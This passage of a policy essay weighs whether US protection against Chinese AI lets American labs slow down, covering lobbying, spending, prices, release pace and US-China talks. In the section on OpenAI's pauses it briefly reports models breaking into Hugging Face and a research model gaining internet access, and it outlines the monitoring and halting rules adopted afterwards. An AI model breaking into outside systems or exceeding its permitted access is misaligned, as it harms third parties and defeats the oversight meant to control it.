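Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the spring of 2026, equal to about 22 minutes of its revenue that quarter. Lobbying is similarly small next to capital spending at the large technology companies. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives 2025 lobbying totals of $26.3 million for Meta, $17.9 million for Amazon, $13.1 million for Alphabet and $9.4 million for Microsoft. Together that is about $67 million, or about $1 for every $6,000 of their capital spending, so spending it all on chips instead would have raised their capital spending by less than 0.02%.

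Lobbying totals leave out campaign money, which is larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups linked to the industry before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of this came from individuals, such as Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, so that money did not compete with a research budget. The whole sum equals less than eight hours of Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026.

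The $37 million in POGO's count is more than six times what DeepSeek said it spent on computing to train V3. The leading companies give up almost nothing to lobby, but an American start-up could not match their lobbying without sacrificing something important.

Lobbying takes up executives' time, which is scarcer than money, but there are no public figures on how much. If protection replaces racing, it must do so mostly by making executives feel safe, and that would show up in what their company builds, releases and charges.

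### Capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centers and chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Their spending plans for 2026, as Fortune reported them in October, add up to as much as $740 billion. Of the four, only Alphabet, Google's parent company, is one of the three leaders, but Amazon and Microsoft build much of the computing capacity that Anthropic and OpenAI rent.

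The leading companies kept increasing their budgets after they had had time to respond to R1, although investors had briefly expected them to spend less. This growth is better evidence of how they responded than Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend $500 billion on American data centers over four years. They announced Stargate on 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, so they must have planned it well before the release.

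Alphabet's capital spending was about $53 billion in 2024, and on 4 February 2025 the company announced that it would spend $75 billion that year. R1 had come out only two weeks earlier, too recently for Alphabet to have planned $22 billion of extra construction in response, so most of the increase was not a reaction to DeepSeek. Alphabet later raised the plan, citing demand for its cloud services, and spent about $91 billion in 2025.

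K3 accounts for even less of the 2026 increase. In February 2026, five months before Moonshot announced the model, Alphabet planned to spend between $175 billion and $185 billion that year. By October the upper figure was $205 billion. More than four-fifths of the planned increase over 2025 therefore predated K3, and the rest may have been unrelated to it.

Anthropic owns little of the hardware it uses, so its spending commitments are a better measure of its investment in computing than its capital spending. Its November 2026 filing disclosed about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. Some large deals predate K3 by many months. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and a $50 billion data center project with the cloud company Fluidstack.

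Anthropic can pay for commitments this large only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, which gives it a strong reason to want protection. The commitments also make it hard to slow down, because even if Washington banned Chinese models, Anthropic's spending would probably keep rising for years under contracts it has already signed. Any effect of protection on its spending would therefore have to appear in new contracts.

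### Prices

OpenAI cut its prices sharply soon after R1 came out. It released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January 2025 at $1.10 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, 63% less than o1-mini. R1 still cost half as much as o3-mini. In June 2025 OpenAI also cut the price of o3, its strongest reasoning model, by 80%, less than two months after releasing it.

Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 at the same price as the previous version, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and customers kept buying. It did not cut the price of its larger Opus models until that November, when it reduced it by two-thirds. Google already sold small models for less than DeepSeek charged for R1, so OpenAI had reason to cut prices because of American competition as well as DeepSeek.

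Liu reports that after K3, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%, and Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 cost $10 per million output tokens at a time when Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40. One user told Liu that GLM-5.2 was as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work, which gives customers like him little reason to pay a higher price.

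These changes need comparing with what would have happened anyway. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. A price cut from p₀ to p₁ is then worth

months of trend = 12 × ln(p₀/p₁) ÷ ln 13

where ln is the natural logarithm. Terra's 20% cut comes to one month of the trend, so it needs no explanation from China. Luna's 80% cut comes to seven and a half months. If Luna was about as new as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released shortly before K3, its price fell much faster than the trend.

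The comparison is rough because Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a certain score with any model, while one company's list price usually stays the same for months and then drops all at once. But a company that sets its price too high at launch and corrects it after a few weeks has usually met more competition than it expected. Liu's account and the timing both suggest that some of that competition came from Chinese models.

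OpenAI cut the prices of Luna and Terra, but Liu reports no cut to the stronger Sol. That fits a market in which Chinese models compete mostly for routine work. Liu reports that Chinese models took the largest share of customers' spending in only seven of nearly 30 kinds of task on OpenRouter. Sellers of closed models can still charge a premium for difficult tasks, and competition from K3 did not obviously change that.

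OpenAI's price cuts are some of the better evidence against the idea that policy replaces racing harder. Officials were threatening to blacklist Moonshot, so a company confident of their help could have kept its prices up and waited. OpenAI either did not expect much help from Washington or did not expect it soon enough.

OpenAI also responded to open models by releasing its own. Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025 the company published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Giving away good models loses OpenAI some sales of its cheaper closed ones, so it would have had little reason to do this if it were relying on the government to remove open rivals. Anthropic did not release an open-weight model in 2025.

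### Release dates and the pace of research

A week after R1's release, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini four days later, but DeepSeek probably did not affect the timing, though it may have affected the price. OpenAI had announced the model in December 2024, and on 17 January, three days before R1, Altman had said it would ship in about two weeks.

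Anthropic released its main models about four months apart in the year before R1 and about two months apart by the fall of 2025. A faster pace is what we would expect if the company were racing harder. But Anthropic also had far more money and computing power by then, and a company can release models more often by making smaller improvements in each one.

Release dates around K3 are even harder to interpret, because the government was delaying some releases. It imposed controls on Anthropic in June, and Axios reports that officials also held up OpenAI's latest model. A burst of releases later in the year could partly reflect these delays. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by October and followed it with GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although in between it shelved one model and paused some training for safety reasons.

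Measures of capability avoid some of these problems. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR had access to internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

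In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed an above-trend result from its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment. But in late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, so the company's account is not entirely consistent.

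Anthropic and Google faced the same Chinese competitors and could expect the same government measures. If these had determined how fast the companies moved, both should have sped up or slowed down together. The difference in their pace more likely comes from how they work and how each measures its own progress.

METR's finding also makes the pace of model improvement a worse measure of a company's effort than it used to be. If AI does a growing share of the research, a company could cut its research budget and still improve its models faster than before. An outsider watching only the models would conclude that it was racing harder. Determining whether protection had made a company ease off would require data on its spending, staff and chip use, as well as the quality of its next model.

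### What would show cause and effect

Lobbying and investment have both risen steeply since 2024, but these companies have also grown in nearly every other way. That growth alone could explain both increases, because a company with ten times the revenue builds more and has more business with the government. Investment can also cause lobbying directly, because data centers need land, power and permits. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group for data center developers, raised its lobbying spending from $125,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to $360,000 in the third, according to OpenSecrets.

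There are only a few quarters to compare, and individual quarters can support either theory. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all spent less on lobbying in the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds in the same quarter, so less lobbying coincided with more competition, which looks like substitution. In the summer of 2026, lobbying reached a record and OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, so lobbying and competition increased together, which looks like the opposite.

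Lobbying also doesn't guarantee protection. Over 2025 the government mostly loosened its chip controls, while the leading companies raised their spending. This fits the idea that protection substitutes for racing, since companies with less protection should then race more. In the second half of 2026 protection looked increasingly likely, with threats against Moonshot in July and the rule on rented chips in November, but no leading company visibly slowed down. That fits the idea poorly, though the November rule is too new to have changed any company's budget.

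A change in protection unrelated to the quality of Chinese models would be more useful evidence. The closest example so far is the US export control on Nvidia's H20 chip, which lasted from April to July 2025. No new Chinese model had made the control less necessary before its reversal. Commerce Secretary Lutnick connected the reversal to a deal with China over rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics.

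During the three months when Chinese companies could not buy the H20, Anthropic released Claude 4 and OpenAI cut the price of o3. After the US reversed the export control, OpenAI released gpt-oss and GPT-5. The leading companies seem to have behaved much the same with and without the control. This is weak evidence, because a three-month loss of the chip would take more than three months to hold back Chinese models, and the companies may have guessed that the control would not last.

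The other approach is to compare customers or companies that the same measure affects differently. Suppose Congress bars Chinese models from defense contractors' work but not from other business. For the price of a leading company's model, the effect of the ban is

effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

where A is the price to defense contractors, B is the price to other businesses, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the ban. If the contractors' price falls from $10 to $9 per million tokens and everyone else's falls from $10 to $4, the effect is −1 + 6, or $5. The ban would have kept the contractors' price $5 higher than it would otherwise have been, which would be substitution, at least for prices. Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected both groups, such as cheaper chips or a new model from Moonshot.

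This comparison works only if the two prices would have moved together without the ban. It would also miss any slowdown in price cuts caused by the ban if a leading company charged all customers the same price.

Research is harder to study in this way because a company trains one model for all its customers. A study would have to compare companies instead, such as Anthropic, which depends on selling access to its models, and Google, which doesn't. With only three leading companies, a single event such as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could distort the result. The data should improve, though, because Anthropic is preparing to go public and listed companies have to report their research spending every quarter. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did so when R1 came out.

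## Whether protection lets leaders slow down or provokes a harder race

A protected company that races less could use the extra time to test its models more thoroughly. Some supporters of chip controls see this as one benefit of slowing China down. Opponents expect China's government to respond to the controls by pushing its own companies to catch up, which would intensify the race.

### The argument that a lead buys time

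Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, and for signs that a model acts against their intentions. A company that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. But if chip controls delay Chinese developers by six months, American companies could spend three more months on testing and still be further ahead of them than before.

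Amodei made this argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), an essay about research into what happens inside AI models. He thought well-enforced chip controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use part of it to get this research working before they built very powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he added that laws and industry standards could manage the race among companies within democracies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to get safety right.

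By mid-2026 the American lead was shorter than Amodei had hoped. In *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, Seth (2026) reports that Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put it at six to nine months on average. Chhabra said it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not distilled American models. On his numbers, distillation shortened the lead by six to nine months, time that American companies could have spent on safety. But Anthropic was asking for tighter controls, and the public evidence suggests that copying contributed less than he claimed. In *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, Gordon (2026) reports that DeepSeek estimated its V4 model was only three to six months behind.

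### Promises to slow down

No leading company seems to have promised to delay its models if export controls lengthen the American lead. OpenAI made a related promise in its 2018 charter, which was to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and help it if that project came close to building human-level AI first. That promise applies when OpenAI is behind, so it doesn't cover how the company would use a lead.

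In February 2026 Time reported that Anthropic had promised, in a new version of its main safety policy, to delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This replaced a stricter promise to stop training whenever safety measures fell short. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

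Kaplan's explanation supports the first half of the argument, since it shows that competition can weaken a company's safety commitments. But Anthropic's competitors include OpenAI and Google. Holding back DeepSeek and Moonshot would not make Anthropic the leader if OpenAI were ahead, so tighter chip controls alone might never trigger the promised delay.

### Why OpenAI paused

OpenAI slowed some of its work three times between July and October 2026. None of the reasons it gave concerned its lead over China.

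The first pause came after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause and new security rules on 18 August. Automated monitors must now alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior. Staff must then stop the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

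OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In late September the company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

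The two pauses add up to about 25 days, and dropping GPT-6.1 Astra probably delayed OpenAI's next release by a month or so. Even the shortest estimate of the American lead, three months, leaves room for delays like these. OpenAI paused even though K3 had just come within a few points of its best model. The pauses show that a leading company will stop for a few weeks when something has visibly gone wrong. Amodei has in mind a much longer wait to prevent a failure nobody has yet seen, and no company has done that.

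Anthropic did not join the August pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that had led OpenAI to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI paused for two weeks while its closest American rival kept going, but it might not have been willing to pause for six months.

### Rivals at home

Axios compared the American companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a slower race, but each gains customers by continuing to race, whether or not the others slow down.

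This limits what chip controls can do for safety. Suppose a company is a months ahead of the best Chinese developer and b months ahead of its nearest American rival. The longest it can wait without anyone overtaking it is the smaller of the two numbers:

longest wait = min(a, b)

In July 2026 Anthropic's best model scored one point higher than OpenAI's on Artificial Analysis's index, so b was probably very small. If b is one month and tighter controls raise a from 7 months to 15, Anthropic can still wait only one month. The extra eight months help only if the American companies all wait together, as a law or an agreement might require. Competitors who agree among themselves to delay products risk breaking antitrust law, so they have a reason to want the government involved.

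Employees of the leading companies asked for that kind of help on 28 July 2026. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison put the number of signers at 1,324. They included Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers worried that AI was speeding up AI research while competition kept any one company from slowing down.

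The statement calls for the ability to slow down later but commits nobody to doing so now. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as meant for use if a slowdown ever becomes necessary. OpenAI also supported the idea as a company, saying that AI might eventually speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

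An international effort would need China's participation, and Amodei signed the statement the day after he asked Washington to deny China powerful chips. The two requests may be compatible, since a country that has fallen behind has more reason to want everyone to slow down. But China's government might reject a slowdown that preserved a gap American controls had helped create. Neither prediction has been tested, because the two governments have not yet negotiated over a slowdown.

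The Trump administration has shown little interest in using the American lead to slow down for safety. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report on the news site ChinaTechNews. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that month that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". The officials who tighten chip controls want the companies to stay as far ahead as possible, so a company that gave up six months of its lead for testing would be working against them. This is the best evidence that protection will not give companies much time for safety, at least under this administration.

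### How Beijing has responded

Those who expect protection to escalate the race describe what international relations scholars call a security dilemma. One country takes a step to protect itself, another sees a threat and takes a step of its own, and both end up less secure. In AI, American controls would lead Beijing to spend more on chips and models, and Washington would then cite Chinese progress as a reason for further controls.

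The two governments' main moves in 2026 look at first like such an exchange.

| Date | Government | Move |
|---|---|---|
| April | China | Ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders |
| 12 June | US | Barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models |
| June and July | China | Discussed limits on foreign access to its best models with leading developers |
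| 8 September | US | Accused six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation |
| 9 September | China | Threatened countermeasures |
| 16 October | China | Proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies |
| 16 November | US | Announced new limits on chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies |

Only one of these Chinese moves was plainly a response to American protection. On 9 September a commerce ministry spokesperson said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). By mid-October the US had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, so China had not had to decide whether to carry out the threat.

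The talks about limiting access to Chinese models had a different motive. China's commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting the most advanced models, both closed and open, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Officials also discussed making leaks of AI technology an offense under the national security law. Two of the article's unnamed sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, against China. If they are right, Beijing was reacting to American progress and might have done the same without any chip controls.

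The October proposal would add 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026). Exporters would need a license for 26 of them and could not export the other 14. Seventeen of the 40 are in solar power and biomedicine, so the proposal is more than an answer to American AI policy. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says the proposal would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws.

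The proposal matters to American companies mainly because it might restrict open weights. It would cover running Chinese models that contain restricted technology on foreign servers, but not using them over the internet from servers in China, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). American clouds could then lose access to some new Chinese models. Their customers could still send requests to China, but careful companies avoid that. A strict version of these controls would therefore protect OpenAI and Anthropic better than anything Washington has done.

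Beijing has not applied its AI export controls strictly. Less than a week after Beijing proposed them, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The source was a social media account affiliated with state television. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that the account also said AI companies could carry on selling "as usual". Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 at about the same time. Chinese developers make money abroad and Beijing wants their models to spread, so it has good reason to keep most weights available.

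### Spending on Chinese chips

China began investing in its own chips well before the American controls on AI chips, although this investment is often cited as the clearest case of escalation. The government's main chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third, which followed the controls of October 2022, was 69% larger than the second, so the controls probably added to an existing effort. The second round may also have been partly a response to American restrictions on sales to Huawei, imposed earlier in 2019.

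Chinese buyers have also been slow to return since Washington loosened some controls. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, which it may buy with a license, because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent had an interest in making the administration's policy look successful. But if he is right about the orders, controls can keep affecting a country's plans after they are loosened.

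None of this shows that Chinese developers are building models faster because of American protection. They are still short of chips, and there are only forecasts about whether Huawei and others can soon make up the shortage.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Protection does not seem to have made cooperation impossible, because the two governments are still talking about AI. They held talks on 19 and 20 September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent judged the talks a success, CNA reported in *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). After the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI, which Trump now calls "super intelligence", and a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear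 what kind of incident would count.

Trump and Xi finished their meetings without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Both had rejected recent calls from within the American technology industry for slower development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced the rule on rented chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting despite friction over the chips. Bessent said afterward that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The new American controls did not prevent that agreement, but it is easier to reach than a limit on AI development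 because neither side has to give up any progress.

Diplomacy may also restrain protection, as it seems to have done before the September summit, when Washington held off blacklisting Chinese developers. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Trump might trade away tougher measures against Chinese developers, so leading companies can't count on getting those measures.

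Rivalry between states can also interfere with safety testing among allies. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute before release. British officials reportedly feared that companies were going along with American protectionism. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, so the refusal did not become a general rule.

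### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable, the public version, had come out days earlier. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export, so the order also covered foreign customers there and some of Anthropic's employees. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

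Officials were concerned about national security, including possible misuse by foreign military intelligence. Anthropic objected that finding a narrow way around a model's safeguards did not justify withdrawing a product with hundreds of millions of users. More than 50 security leaders, from companies including Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to reverse the decision (Kachwala, *Cyber leaders urge U.S. to lift curbs on Anthropic’s security models*). They argued that rival models had similar hacking abilities, so the order took good tools from defenders without stopping attackers.

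The government lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards. Fable probably returned on 1 July, which would make the interruption 19 days. Mythos took longer, and on 8 July only some "trusted" American organizations could use it.

There is no sign that Anthropic's lobbying on China led to the order. But the government applied the same national security reasoning to Anthropic's product that Anthropic had long applied to chips. The order did little to keep Chinese customers away, because Anthropic does not sell in China. It mostly hurt Anthropic and customers in the United States and allied countries.

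Analysts expected Chinese developers to benefit. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that companies and governments would look at alternatives, including Chinese open models and those of Mistral and Cohere. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* quotes Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, as saying that much of the world would prefer Chinese open models "at least on the margin". These predictions are plausible because the order showed that users can lose access to a closed American model overnight, which can't happen with weights they have downloaded.

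There is much less evidence that buyers moved. Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% on the Monday after the order, but the company had also just released GLM-5.2, its best model so far. Chinese models had led American ones on OpenRouter every week since late April, more than six weeks before the order. The order cannot have caused that lead, though it may have widened it.

Anthropic's sales do not show an obvious loss either. Its revenue grew by 144% in the quarter that included most of the interruption, and by 47% in the next one. Even without the interruption, the company would have found it hard to more than double its revenue again. Some customers who wanted a replacement may have chosen another American company. Japan, for example, suggested that it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defenses.

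Comparing companies that depended on Anthropic in early June with similar ones that depended on OpenAI would give a clearer answer. The comparison could still understate the effect, because OpenAI's customers may also have worried that the government would do the same to OpenAI.
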